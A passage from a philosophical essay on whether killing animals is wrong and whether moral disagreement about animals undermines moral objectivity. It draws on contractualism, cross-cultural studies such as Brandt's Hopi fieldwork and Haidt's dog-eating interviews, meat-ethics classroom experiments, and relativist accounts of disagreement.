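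Many readers will think this gets the explanation backwards. Astrid's character seems bad because of what she is willing to do to the cat. If psychologists found that people who torture cats are kind to humans, few of us would conclude that the torture doesn't wrong the cats. Carruthers can say that a kind person helps an animal for the animal's own sake, and that the link with humans only explains why such kindness is a virtue. But the wrongness of hurting the cat would still depend on how people treat one another. Anyone who is more confident that Astrid wrongs her cat than that contractualism is correct has a good reason to reject the theory, or to treat it as an account of only part of morality.

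### Eight frameworks and forty contributors

*Ethical arguments that support intentional animal killing*, a review by forty contributors, appeared in Frontiers in Ecology and Evolution in October 2025. Most of the contributors work in ecology, wildlife management, fisheries or related fields, including some at government units that control pest animals, and a few work in philosophy, law or theology. They argue that eight ethical frameworks each permit some intentional killing of animals: consequentialism, deontology, religious ethics, virtue ethics, care ethics, contractarianism, particularism and environmental ethics. They conclude that it is incorrect to call such killing categorically unethical, and suggest that people have a responsibility to kill animals in the ways these frameworks support.

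The claim that some killing is permissible is well supported. Few people object when a vet puts down a dog that is dying in pain. Even Regan allowed that when everyone would suffer equal harm, it is better to override the rights of a few than the rights of many. In his example, killing one trapped miner would save fifty others. The contributors apply this principle to conservationists who wipe out a small number of invasive rats on an island to save many more seabirds. The principle doesn't support the pig farmer, since killing his pig doesn't save any others.

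Some of the review's other arguments are weaker. It argues that killing some or even most animals is permissible because nobody has a caring relationship with every animal, but the same reasoning would permit killing people, since nobody has a caring relationship with every human being either. It also claims that an unexpected gunshot to the head can kill an animal without harming it, but on the deprivation account the shot may be the worst harm the animal ever suffers. Finally, it grants that consequentialist calculations involve so much subjective judgement that they may lead to "almost any outcome", which makes them poor evidence that any particular killing is justified.

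Their treatment of particularism comes close to abandoning objective standards. Particularists think that whether an act is right depends on the details of the case and cannot be worked out from general principles. Each case could still have one correct answer. But the contributors add that prevailing cultures and societies should define which reasons for killing are good enough, citing the saying "when in Rome, do as the Romans do". If local opinion decides which reasons are good, this is very close to cultural relativism.

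The agreement among the frameworks is also limited, because they permit different killings for different reasons. For example, a religion may permit a sacrifice that saves no other animal, and environmental ethics may permit a cull that no religion requires. A defender of painless pig farming would therefore have to show that the correct framework permits it.

### What the facts can settle

The disagreement about the farmer's pig is partly about facts, such as whether pigs are sentient, whether this one would have had ten good years, and how aware it was of its own future. Fast-growing commercial pigs often go lame, so ten good years may be an overestimate.

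The evidence of sentience is strong for pigs and less certain for many other animals. The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, which scientists and philosophers launched in April 2024, says there is strong scientific support for attributing conscious experience to mammals and birds, and at least a realistic possibility of it in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including octopuses, crabs and insects. Later that year, researchers at the University of Gothenburg recorded brain responses in shore crabs when they applied vinegar or pressure to the crabs' soft tissues. This shows that signals of possible damage reach the brain, which makes it more likely that the crabs feel pain but doesn't prove it.

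The declaration ends with the evaluative claim that it is irresponsible to ignore a realistic possibility that an animal is conscious when making decisions that affect it. Brain recordings alone can't support that claim. The declaration also doesn't say whether killing a conscious animal painlessly is wrong.

Awareness of the future is harder to test. In experiments at Cambridge published in 2007, western scrub-jays stored food in a compartment where they had learned they would get no breakfast, which looks like planning for the next morning. McMahan thinks that most farm animals have some connection to their futures, pigs more than cows and cows more than chickens. In 2011 Singer thought it reasonable to suppose that some animals have no desires about the future, and that such an animal loses no more by a painless death than by falling asleep, provided another takes its place. The philosopher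 Lori Gruen replies that a cow walking towards greener grass wants something she will get only if she stays alive, so killing her painlessly would frustrate that desire even if she has no concept of death.

Gruen's example makes it less plausible that cows live wholly in the present, but a desire that lasts a minute doesn't connect a cow very closely to the next ten years. How much such desires matter is an evaluative question. Objectivists who agreed on every fact about the pig's mental life could still disagree about whether to discount its loss, whether another pig could make up for it, and whether the pig has a right to live. Better evidence about awareness of the future would affect McMahan's verdict, but not that of someone who measures the loss only by the good years taken away. It would affect Carruthers's verdict only if it showed that pigs were rational agents, in which case he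 would give them full moral standing.

### Whether every question about killing has an answer

McMahan says his account doesn't fix the relative weights of the amount of good life lost and psychological connection. There may be a correct weighting that nobody has found. Or there may be no exact correct weighting, just as no exact number of hairs separates bald men from the rest. In that case, some claims about killing would be neither determinately true nor determinately false, even if it is objectively true that cruelty is wrong.

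This wouldn't make every question about killing indeterminate. In the example of the 400 meals, the pig's interest outweighs the diners' if the pig's future counts for more than about three per cent. If every reasonable weight lies between 10 and 50 per cent, the pig's interest is determinately stronger, although there is no exact fact about how much stronger. If the reasonable weights range from 1 to 10 per cent, there may be no fact about whose interest is stronger.

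Russ Shafer-Landau argued in "Ethical Disagreement, Ethical Objectivism and Moral Indeterminacy" (1994) that objectivists can accept gaps of this kind and use them to explain why some disagreements never end. Ronald Dworkin warned in "Objectivity and Truth" (1996) against treating indeterminacy as the default whenever the arguments seem evenly balanced. Someone who can't decide whether the farmer did wrong is uncertain, but the claim that there is no answer needs its own argument. Dworkin's warning applies to most of the disagreement about the pig. Regan and Carruthers each give reasons for thinking the other is mistaken, and their failure to persuade each other doesn't show that they are wrong to look for an answer.

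The case for indeterminacy is stronger when a single theory relies on a property that comes in degrees. *Contractualism and Animals* allows that a theory could give rights only to rational agents and leave it indeterminate whether many humans who are borderline cases have them. Carruthers rejects that option because people would abuse a vague rule, so he thinks rational agents would agree to protect every human being. Legislators could similarly draw a definite line for animals, for example by banning the slaughter of great apes but not of chickens.

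If the moral facts leave a range of acceptable lines between permissible and wrongful killing, two societies could choose different lines without either making a mistake. Objectivists already accept this kind of local variation about which side of the road to drive on. For a killing inside the range, a relativist can say that "the farmer did wrong" is true by one society's standards and false by another's, whereas on this view the sentence has no determinate truth value in either society. A society that permitted people to torture the animals would be outside the range, wherever it drew the line on killing them.

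## How deep disagreement about animals goes

Objectivists can accept that two societies may draw slightly different lines on killing animals without either being mistaken. Much of the disagreement about animals is wider than that, since some people will not kill an insect and others enjoy bullfights. J. L. Mackie thought that variation on this scale was evidence against objective values, and he argued separately that such values would be "queer", or unlike anything else in the universe.

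### Ways of life

Mackie called this the argument from relativity. It starts from differences in moral codes between societies and periods, and in moral beliefs between groups within a society. Mackie knew that disagreement alone doesn't prove there is nothing to be right about, since scientists disagree too. But he thought scientists disagree because they draw speculative conclusions from too little evidence, whereas moral disagreement comes from differences in how people live. In his view, people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, rather than living monogamously because they approve of it.

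The same could be true of moral beliefs about animals. A child in a herding family helps to slaughter sheep long before anyone asks her whether it is wrong, while a child in a Jain family learns to step around insects. Mackie would say that each child's moral beliefs reflect the life she leads. He would find this more plausible than the view that both children perceive the same objective values, at least one of them very badly.

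The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) points out that Mackie's explanation is compatible with objective moral facts. The Jain child might have learned a moral truth from her family, just as most children learn from adults that the earth is round. If Mackie is right about where moral codes come from, moral facts aren't needed to explain why the codes differ. That removes one possible reason for believing in moral facts, but gives no reason to think there are none.

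A stronger argument needs a premise linking truth to agreement, such as the philosopher David Wiggins's suggestion that if something is true, people will come to agree about it under favourable circumstances. If that holds for moral truths, and people would still disagree about killing animals in the best circumstances anyone could hope for, then there is no moral truth about killing animals. Sneddon (2009) sets out a related argument that compares ethics with science. Scientists from very different cultures can usually agree about which explanations succeed, and realists about science say this is because the scientists are discovering how things are. If people who are equally well placed to judge still disagree about ethics, moral realists can't appeal to agreement in the same way.

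Both arguments depend on fundamental disagreement, the kind that would remain even if each side had the facts right and reasoned well. They don't require most people to disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Moral Psychology* suggests that agreement under ideal conditions should leave only minimal dissent. But an objectivist can reply to any list of strange customs that the people who follow them may have different information or may not have thought very hard.

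### The cow that might be a grandmother

In *The Challenge of Cultural Relativism*, a chapter of *The Elements of Moral Philosophy*, Rachels gives an example of how customs can mislead. He imagines a poor society where people don't have enough to eat but refuse to eat their cows. They seem to value cows far more than Americans do. But suppose they believe that human souls enter the bodies of animals after death, so that any cow may be somebody's grandmother. Americans also think it is wrong to eat one's grandmother, so the two societies disagree about whether she could be in the cow.

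As Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993) recount in *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?*, the anthropologist Richard Shweder and his colleagues found that people in the Indian town of Bhubaneswar thought it wrong for a widow to eat fish, while Americans saw this as an arbitrary local rule. The psychologist Elliot Turiel and his colleagues objected that the two groups had different beliefs about fish. People in Bhubaneswar thought that fish stimulates a woman's sexual appetite, so a widow who ate it would act on her urges and offend her dead husband's spirit. Americans could agree that it is wrong to insult one's husband but doubt that fish has this effect, and neither group was concerned about the fish itself.

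Rachels's cow example is invented, and it shows only that customs can differ without values differing. To explain a real taboo this way, one would have to find out whether people hold the factual belief, and whether they would start eating cows if they gave up that belief. They might not, because someone who has always treated cows gently in case one was her grandmother could stop believing in reincarnation and find that she now cares about the cows themselves.

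Rachels also argues that societies share more values than their customs suggest, because no society could last if it let its babies die, placed no value on honesty or allowed its members to murder one another. This is plausible, but it gives little reason to expect agreement about animals. A society can treat pigs as badly as it likes and still raise children, keep promises and prevent murder. If every society needs a common core of morality to survive, most of the disagreement about animals lies outside that core.

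### Brandt and the Hopi

The philosopher Richard Brandt looked for factual differences like the one in Rachels's example. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Moral Philosophy*, he and another philosopher, John Ladd, investigated relativism partly by doing their own ethnography in Native American communities. Brandt worked among the Hopi of Arizona, asking people what they approved and disapproved of and pressing them for their reasons. Some found his questions hard and were amazed by the suggestion that an ethical question might have no right answer. He published the results in *Hopi Ethics* (1954) and returned to them in a textbook, *Ethical Theory* (1959).

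Brandt had the impression that the Hopi disapproved of hurting animals much less strongly than suburban Philadelphians would, and certainly less than he did. Hopi children often caught birds and kept them as pets, tying strings to their legs and playing with them roughly enough to break their legs or pull off their wings. Few of the birds lived long. One man told Brandt that the birds sometimes got tired and died, and that "nobody objects to this". Another said that his son brought birds home, but they died because there was nothing to feed them. Brandt also described the "chicken pull", a game played in the American Southwest in which riders gallop past a chicken buried up to its neck in sand and try to yank it out. They then fight over the chicken, and whoever ends up with the most of it wins.

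Brandt considered beliefs that might explain the difference. If the Hopi had thought that animals were unconscious machines, or that a bird that suffered in this life would receive a great reward in the next, they might have shared the Philadelphians' moral principles. He looked for such a belief in every way he could think of and found none. If anything, the Hopi seemed to regard animals as closer to human beings than most white Americans did. He concluded that the two groups probably had a basic difference of attitude, and that people with the same beliefs about an act can still judge it differently, though he admitted that the question was not settled.

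The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams criticises this conclusion in *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997). Feleppa (2000), in *Book Review*, describes the book as a defence of moral objectivity against, among other things, the unjustified acceptance of relativism. Moody-Adams argues that what an act means to the people who perform it depends on the rest of their way of life. To show that the Hopi and the Philadelphians fundamentally disagreed, Brandt would have had to show that both understood tying up a bird in the same way. She thinks this may be impossible. She also rejects the idea that a culture is a unified whole with a single moral outlook that a few members can report to a visitor.

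John Doris and Stephen Stich, who have used psychology and anthropology to study moral disagreement, reply to the first objection that if nobody can tell whether people in another culture are judging the same act, nobody can tell whether they agree either. Rachels then could not say that the cow-sparing society shares American values. Brandt's questions were also fairly specific. The Hopi knew that a broken wing hurts a bird, whatever the game means to the child.

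Her objection to treating cultures as units is harder to answer. Brandt interviewed the Hopi, but he compared them with suburban Philadelphians, whose feelings he judged mainly by his own sense of what they would be. Those people ate chickens, and some of them hunted. A Hopi philosopher who toured an American slaughterhouse might have reported that Americans were strangely indifferent to animals' pain, and found no factual belief that explained it. The two groups may have differed less in how much they cared about pain than in which animals they allowed to be hurt, and by whom.

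Brandt also tested only part of what makes a disagreement fundamental. He had good evidence that factual error didn't explain the Hopi attitude, but much less evidence about what the Hopi would have thought after discussing it at length and with care. The man who said that nobody objected was describing what his neighbours did, not defending it against someone who objected. The realist David Brink counts a lack of systematic reflection as a shortcoming that can explain moral disagreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that confident estimates of how much disagreement is fundamental are premature until philosophers settle what counts as a shortcoming. They disagree, for example, about whether emotions distort moral judgement or help people see what matters.

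### Eating the family dog

Haidt and his colleagues studied the question through structured interviews instead of fieldwork. They told people several stories about acts that seem offensive but hurt nobody. In one, a car kills a family's dog outside their house. The family has heard that dog meat is delicious, so they cut up the body, cook it and eat it for dinner.

Haidt and colleagues interviewed 360 people in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities, Porto Alegre in the wealthy south and Recife in the poor north-east. In each city they chose 30 adults (aged 19 to 26) and 30 children (aged 10 to 12) of high social class, and the same numbers of low social class. After each story, the interviewer asked whether the act was wrong and why, whether it hurt anyone, whether seeing it would bother the listener, and whether someone should stop or punish the people who did it. Finally, the interviewer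 described one country where people often do this and another where they never do, and asked whether both customs were all right or one of them was bad. The researchers counted anyone who called one of the customs bad as judging the act universally wrong.

The table gives the percentages for the dog story.

| Group | Adults: stop or punish | Adults: universally wrong | Children: stop or punish | Children: universally wrong |
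|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recife, low class | 57 | 60 | 100 | 97 |
| Recife, high class | 40 | 13 | 87 | 80 |
| Porto Alegre, low class | 50 | 60 | 57 | 80 |
| Porto Alegre, high class | 33 | 17 | 47 | 53 |
| Philadelphia, low class | 80 | 57 | 67 | 80 |
| Philadelphia, high class | 10 | 7 | 43 | 27 |

Class made more difference than country in most comparisons. The high-class adults were university students, and those in Philadelphia had more in common with students in Brazil than with poorer people in their own city. This is awkward for cultural relativists, because if Philadelphia's code settles whether the family did wrong, they have to say which group's code that is. Of the Philadelphia students, 7 per cent thought eating the dog was universally wrong, compared with 57 per cent of the people outside a nearby McDonald's. The researchers recruited the groups in different ways, and in Philadelphia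 the groups also differed by race, so class may not be the whole explanation.

Different beliefs about harm don't explain much of the result. About a third of the adults thought the meal might harm someone, usually the family, who might get ill. But the differences between classes remained when the researchers combined all the offensive stories and counted only answers from people who said an act was harmless and would bother them. Students tended to condemn an act if they thought it hurt someone. In most of the other groups, whether an act would bother people predicted their condemnation better than whether they thought it was harmful.

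This disagreement looks more like a difference in values than anything in Rachels's example, and it is better documented than Brandt's. But it is about whether an act can be wrong when it harms nobody, not about killing. The car killed the dog, and eating it afterwards frustrates none of its interests. A student who doesn't object to the meal and a labourer who wants to punish the family could agree completely about how people should treat living dogs. Their disagreement is closer to Cora Diamond's question about why people don't eat their dead.

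Participants also had little time to think. An adult interview took about 25 minutes and covered eight stories. Many people were sure that an act was wrong but struggled to say why. One child who heard about a woman cleaning her bathroom with a cut-up flag suggested that the flag might clog the drain. Some of these people and some of the students might have changed their minds after a longer discussion.

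### Surveys in many countries

Larger surveys have found more agreement about animals than a list of customs would suggest. In *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), Edmond Awad and colleagues asked visitors to a website whom a self-driving car should spare if its brakes failed. They collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Some choices set humans against cats and dogs, and sparing the humans was one of the three strongest preferences overall. This preference was much weaker in a group of countries that included most of Latin America, but even there people usually chose the humans. The visitors were volunteers, many of them young men, so they don't represent their countries very well.

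People can put humans first in an emergency and still care a good deal about animals. For *Animal welfare at slaughter* (2023), Michelle Sinclair and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 people in 14 countries, including Brazil, China, India, Nigeria and the United States. In nearly every country, most respondents said it mattered to them that animals did not suffer during slaughter.

If these answers are sincere, few people anywhere think that an animal's pain counts for nothing or that it counts as much as a person's. Views between those extremes vary widely, and include those of a shopper who buys pork with slight regret and a vegetarian who would still save a child before a pig. People can also give the same survey answer and mean different things. Someone who says that suffering at slaughter matters may want slaughterhouses to use sharper knives or may want them to close. Surveys can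 show how many people in each country hold a view, but Mackie's argument depends on how many would still hold it after learning the facts and thinking it through.

### What happens when people hear an argument

One way to approach that question is to give people an argument and see what they do. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) tried this with 1,143 students in four large philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside. About half read an article in which Rachels argues that enjoying the taste of meat doesn't justify the suffering of factory-farmed animals. They discussed it for 50 minutes and could watch an eleven-minute film that included scenes from factory farms. The others read and discussed an article by Singer about giving to charity.

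Among the researchers, Peter Singer and Bradford Cokelet expected the students who discussed meat to buy less of it, while Eric Schwitzgebel expected no detectable difference. About a week later, 43 per cent of the students in the meat group agreed that it is unethical to eat factory-farmed meat, compared with 29 per cent in the charity group. The researchers also obtained receipts for 13,642 campus purchases by 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, a price chosen to exclude most snacks, the share containing meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent in the meat group and stayed at 52 per cent in the charity group.

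The experiment was not perfectly random. Students chose their discussion sections without knowing the topics, but the researchers couldn't fully balance the groups. The teaching assistants chose which topic to teach, and all those who taught the meat sections were vegetarians. In a second test, students received a voucher for a campus restaurant, and 10 per cent of each group bought a vegetarian or vegan item. But few students used their vouchers, so this test could easily have missed a small effect.

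Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (*Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, 2023) repeated the experiment in 2019 with 730 students, all of whom read Rachels. This time most of the teaching assistants ate meat, and about half the discussions began with the film. The share of students who agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37 to 54 per cent, and the film made no detectable difference to their opinions. At the end of the class, 39 per cent anonymously pledged to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. Among the 113 students whose receipts were available, meat purchases fell from 51 to 42 per cent of larger purchases. The share hardly changed among 226 students not taking the courses, though the researchers picked these students by their identity numbers rather than assigning students to groups at random.

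These results make it hard to claim that people's views about animals are as fixed as a dislike of cheese. One reading and an hour of discussion moved about one student in six from not agreeing to agreeing. The students weren't simply repeating what they had read, since in the first experiment those who read that spending on luxuries is wrong were, if anything, less willing to give up luxuries than the other group.

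It is less clear that reasons moved the students. Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that they may have responded to the argument, to their emotions or to the example of people around them. Students' opinions about meat were only weakly related to what they bought. In the 2019 experiment, students were more likely to take the pledge if their assistant had said they were vegetarian than if the assistant had said they ate meat, and one student encouraged others by standing up and announcing a pledge. The required reading also argued for only one side, although the assistants raised objections to it, and a class that read Carruthers might have shifted in the opposite direction.

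The effects may not last, and they rarely turn anyone vegetarian. In the first experiment, the researchers found only one student who seemed to have stopped buying meat after the class. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe another experiment, in which Andrew Jalil and colleagues taught economics students about meat's effects on health and the climate. Meat fell from about 58 to 54 per cent of these students' purchases, then returned to about its earlier level by the end of the year. *Educational Presentations Reduce Meat Consumption Across Two Universities* reports that short videos also changed what students ordered, but its two experiments had only 39 and 102 participants, and the effect was weaker in the larger one.

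Faunalytics' *Teen Attitudes And Ethics On Animal Experimentation* describes a study in which some of the teenagers' judgements were harder to shift than others. The study found that 87.5 per cent of the students ranked people above all other animals, with dogs, monkeys and pigs just below and mice, fish and beetles much lower. After a workshop on animal ethics, the students were more inclined to weigh the costs and benefits of using animals, but some of this change had disappeared six months later.

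Even after reading an argument against the worst kind of farming, 46 per cent of the Riverside students did not agree that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical. An optimistic objectivist could still see the students as on their way to agreement, but nobody asked them about a pig that lives well and dies without pain. A better test would follow people who had spent years on the question and knew the best arguments on both sides.

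### What philosophers think and eat

In a survey published in 2014, Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust asked American professors about regularly eating the meat of mammals such as cows and pigs. Sixty per cent of the ethicists rated it as morally bad, compared with 45 per cent of other philosophers and 19 per cent of professors in other fields. But 37 per cent of the ethicists reported eating mammal meat at their last evening meal, as did 33 per cent of the other philosophers and 45 per cent of the professors in other fields. These differences were too small to be statistically reliable.

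These figures suggest that studying ethics makes people more likely to think that eating meat is wrong, though people who already worry about animals may also be more likely to study ethics. They also show that disagreement about meat is hard to measure by watching people eat. Someone who observed only what ethicists ate might wrongly conclude that most of them approve of eating beef.

In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, David Bourget and David Chalmers asked philosophers around the world whether it is permissible to eat animals and animal products in ordinary circumstances. About 48 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that people may eat both, 26 per cent that they may eat products such as milk and eggs but not animals, and 18 per cent that they may eat neither. So roughly 45 per cent thought it wrong to eat meat, almost as many as thought it permissible. In the same survey, about 62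 per cent accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26 per cent towards anti-realism.

Philosophers may disagree less about factory farming. Schwitzgebel and colleagues say that philosophers who write about meat mostly agree that a typical North American would do better to eat less factory-farmed meat. They mainly disagree about whether avoiding it is a duty or merely good. This group is narrower than the one surveyed, and people who see no moral problem with eating meat have less reason to write about it. Still, someone who thinks it is acceptable to eat a pig from a good farm can consistently condemn the farms that most pigs come from.

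The philosopher Sarah McGrath uses disagreements like this one to argue that many people lack moral knowledge. On her view, you don't know something if somebody else denies it and you have no more reason to think that they are mistaken than that you are. If a vegetarian philosopher respects her meat-eating colleagues and can find no sign that they have reasoned worse than she has, then neither she nor they would know whether eating meat is wrong.

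McGrath's argument depends on opinion being fairly evenly divided, because she thinks being an outlier is a reason not to count someone as an equally good judge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites research that found clear majorities on several debated moral questions, but the PhilPapers figures suggest that there is no clear majority on eating meat in ordinary circumstances. Some philosophers also deny that people should lose confidence whenever an equally good judge disagrees. The principle that they should may count against itself, since equally good judges disagree about it.

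Even if McGrath is right, her conclusion is only about what people know now. A jury may be unable to tell who killed a man, but somebody killed him. Similarly, the vegetarian and her colleagues might all have reason to be less sure, and one side could still be correct. A relativist needs the further claim that nothing they could learn would settle the matter, and the survey had no question about that. The large number of realists doesn't prove that realism is true, but it does show that many people who know moral disagreement well don't think it refutes realism.

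### Enoch's defence of realism

David Enoch thinks disagreement seems more threatening to moral objectivity than it is because people run several different arguments together. One argument, based on tolerance, is that it would be arrogant for a campaigner in Delhi to tell people in Nagaland that she is simply right about killing dogs and they are wrong, so perhaps neither side is right. Enoch replies that this confuses reasons for acting with reasons for believing. The campaigner may have excellent reasons to be polite or say nothing, but those reasons aren't evidence about whether killing dogs is wrong.

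Another argument is that descriptive relativism by itself shows there is no objective moral truth. That would follow only if neither side in a moral disagreement could be mistaken, and Enoch thinks nobody has a reason to believe this unless they have already rejected realism.

Disagreement would be a serious problem if moral truths were self-evident in the sense that nobody who understood them could doubt them. A diner who has never cared about pigs can understand the claim that a pig's pain matters as much as a person's and still doubt it. Enoch thinks realists should deny that moral truths are self-evident in this sense, but he admits that they then need another account of how people know moral truths. Sidgwick and Singer can still call their principles self-evident in a weaker sense, on which a person may need to reflect before she sees that they are true, but they would have to explain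 why so many people reflect and don't see it.

Mackie claimed that ways of life explain moral disagreement better than objective values do. Enoch thinks realists should be able to meet this challenge. They can point to missing information, prejudice, self-interest and a lack of imagination, which also cause disagreement about other subjects. Derek Parfit argued that people have been doing ethics without religious constraints for only a short time, so it is too early to give up hope of agreement.

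These explanations work well for disagreement about factory farming, since many customers know little about the farms, would rather not find out and enjoy the meat. They work much less well for the disagreement between Regan and Carruthers, who both spent years studying the moral standing of animals. The two men disagreed about some facts, since Carruthers once argued that animals' pains are not conscious. But in his contractualist case against animals' moral standing he grants that they can suffer, so he and Regan would still have disagreed if he had given up his view about consciousness. Realists can reply that the question is very general and difficult, and that some moral truths may be impossible for anyone to know. But if they say this about every question on which careful people disagree, their claim that people can discover moral truths begins to look empty.

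They could also say that some of these questions have no determinate answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection to relying heavily on this. If a question had no answer, competent people who studied it long enough would probably notice and stop holding confident views about it. Regan and Carruthers never stopped holding theirs. The objection makes indeterminacy a poor explanation of the fiercest disputes, though it isn't decisive, since people can argue for years about a borderline case without realising it is one.

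Enoch thinks that the most serious arguments in this area don't really depend on disagreement. For example, William Tolhurst argues that a moral belief, as realists understand it, is justified only if there could not be someone who had the same evidence, reasoned just as well and believed the opposite. He thinks there could always be such a person. This argument doesn't require evidence of what the Hopi or philosophers actually believe, because an imagined case is enough. A diner could know everything a vegetarian knows about pigs, make no mistake in her reasoning and still believe that a pig's pain doesn't matter. The vegetarian would then have to explain how she can see that it matters when the diner can't.

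Tolhurst considers the reply that the vegetarian might have a special ability to recognise moral truths, and he leaves open whether realists can make a good case for such an ability. A realist could also reject his premise, because two people might reasonably draw different conclusions from the same evidence. But if the vegetarian claims a special ability, the diner can ask how she got it, and why anyone should think it reflects the truth about pigs rather than the habits of the people who raised her.

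## What people mean when they disagree about eating animals

Tolhurst assumes that the vegetarian and the diner contradict each other. Relativists can't assume this, because many of their theories imply that people from different communities who seem to disagree are really talking about different standards.

*Moral Relativism, Metalinguistic Negotiation, and the Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (Sodoma 2021) discusses this problem with an example about eating animals. Two people whose communities have very different moral norms meet and argue, perhaps through a translator, about whether eating animals is wrong. To fill in the details, suppose that one is a Jain shopkeeper and the other is a sheep farmer whose neighbours all regard lamb as ordinary food. Both could live well without meat. The shopkeeper says that eating animals is wrong, and the farmer says it isn't.

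### How the disagreement gets lost

If "wrong" means "forbidden by our standards", the shopkeeper and the farmer are both right, and they disagree no more than two people reporting the weather in different towns. Philosophers call this the problem of lost disagreement. It is awkward for relativists because they often cite such disputes as evidence for their view.

Sodoma presents the problem as a dilemma. She thinks that relativists about communities want to say both that different moral codes give conflicting verdicts and that the codes are in some sense on a par. But it seems that they can't say both:

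1. Either the shopkeeper and the farmer really disagree or they don't.
2. If they do, at least one of them is mistaken, so the codes are not on a par.
3. If they don't, their views are compatible, so the codes do not conflict.

The second step relies on an argument from the philosopher Crispin Wright. The shopkeeper believes eating animals is wrong, and the farmer believes it is not. One of these beliefs must be false, and anyone who believes something false has made a mistake.

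Sodoma also wants relativists to explain why a disagreement can give people a reason to think again. If two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 each and the other $45, both should check their sums. If they disagree about whether licorice is tasty, neither needs to reconsider. The dispute between the shopkeeper and the farmer about eating animals seems more like the one about the bill, at least to the extent that each might learn something from it.

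### Three ways out

Relativists can reject the third step and say that two views can be incompatible even if the people who hold them don't disagree. According to Sodoma, Carol Rovane and J. David Velleman both do this. Rovane thinks that the beliefs of people in different moral worlds have no logical relation to one another, so the farmer's belief doesn't contradict the shopkeeper's, yet nobody could hold both. Sodoma objects that this changes logic just to solve the problem. Velleman says that a practical disagreement remains. That seems right, since nobody can both eat the lamb and refuse it, but Sodoma objects that Velleman doesn't develop the idea. Rovane and Velleman also have to explain why the shopkeeper and the farmer are so sure that they disagree.

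According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rovane also accepts the consequence that people in different moral worlds might not be able to teach each other anything about morality. Suppose the farmer gives up lamb after long talks with the shopkeeper. Rovane would have to say either that they had shared a world all along, or that the farmer moved to another world without finding out that he had been wrong.

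A second group of relativists denies that when two people disagree, one of them must be mistaken. On their view, "eating animals is wrong" means the same thing whether the shopkeeper or the farmer says it, but its truth depends on a set of standards. Max Kölbel defends a view of this kind. In John MacFarlane's version, the standards are those of whoever assesses the claim, so the shopkeeper's claim is true when she assesses it and false when the farmer does. They disagree because one asserts exactly what the other denies. The disagreement is faultless in the sense that each believes something true by their own standards, though MacFarlane finds the phrase "faultless disagreement" unhelpful.

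This preserves the disagreement but makes it hard to see why it should bother anyone. The shopkeeper wants to believe what is true by her standards, and the farmer's denial is no evidence of what that is. He could still show her that she has misapplied her standards, for example by pointing out exceptions she has forgotten. But if she has applied them correctly, she has no more reason to reconsider than someone who likes licorice has on meeting someone who doesn't.

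Harman and Wong suggest a third approach, which combines relativism with part of expressivism. On this view, the shopkeeper states a truth about her standards and expresses disapproval of eating animals, while the farmer expresses no such disapproval. Their statements are compatible, but their attitudes conflict. Sodoma replies that the same dilemma applies to the attitudes. If one attitude is correct and the other is not, the codes behind them are not on a par. If neither is incorrect, the disagreement is faultless again. She also doubts that people would see any point in arguing about attitudes that can't be correct or incorrect. Her doubt seems too strong, because two people who have to plan a shared meal have a reason to try to change each other's attitudes. But wanting to change the farmer's attitude doesn't give the shopkeeper a reason to reconsider her own.

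### Negotiating over a word

Sodoma's own solution comes from Plunkett and Sundell (2013), *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*. In one of their examples, Oscar and Callie taste the chili they are cooking, and Oscar says it is spicy while Callie says it isn't. They agree about how it tastes, so neither is telling the other anything new about the chili. Plunkett and Sundell think the two cooks are negotiating over how hot a chili must be to count as "spicy", which matters because cooks tend to stop adding spice once they agree that a chili is "spicy". They call this a metalinguistic negotiation, a dispute in which people advocate competing ways of using a word by using it in those ways.

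In another of their examples, people on a sports radio show argued about whether the racehorse Secretariat belonged on a list of the greatest athletes of the twentieth century. They knew how fast he was and which races he had won, but they disagreed about whether "athlete" should cover horses, perhaps because they disagreed about which creatures deserve that kind of praise. The slogan "meat is murder" can work the same way. A campaigner who wears it on a T-shirt knows that no court would convict a butcher of murder, but wants people to respond to slaughter as they respond to murder.

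On Sodoma's account, what the shopkeeper and the farmer literally say is true, because each is talking about their own community's standards. But each also recommends those standards as the ones that "wrong" should stand for, and these recommendations conflict. One of them can also be mistaken. Plunkett and Sundell think the function of moral words is to help people decide how to treat others, what to hold one another responsible for and how to live. The farmer is at fault for using his own standards if Jain standards serve this function better, but neither person is at fault if both sets serve it equally well. The shopkeeper can't tell in advance which is the case, so meeting the farmer gives her some reason to think again.

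The shopkeeper will probably protest that she is talking about sheep, not about a word. Sodoma answers that speakers are often wrong about how their language works. Plunkett and Sundell add that a dispute can matter for reasons other than its immediate topic. A couple might argue about whether Subarus are good cars because they have to buy a car. Similarly, the shopkeeper might negotiate how to use the word "wrong" because she cares about sheep. But Sodoma applies this account only to disputes between communities. On this account, the shopkeeper is talking about sheep when she tells another Jain that eating animals is wrong, but negotiating over a word when she says the same thing to the farmer, even though she notices no difference.

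Relativists who accept this solution have to give up the idea that all moral codes are equally good. Sodoma therefore thinks it suits only some of them, such as Wong and Velleman, who already believe that moralities have a function. In disputes about animals, much depends on what that function is. If it is to help people cooperate, the farmer's standards may serve it as well as the shopkeeper's, and then neither would have anything to learn from the other about sheep. If it includes treating animals as they deserve, the two would have to settle what animals deserve, which is what they were already arguing about. Sodoma allows that people can also be mistaken about the function, but her theory doesn't help them find out whether they are.

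### Different concepts instead of relative truth

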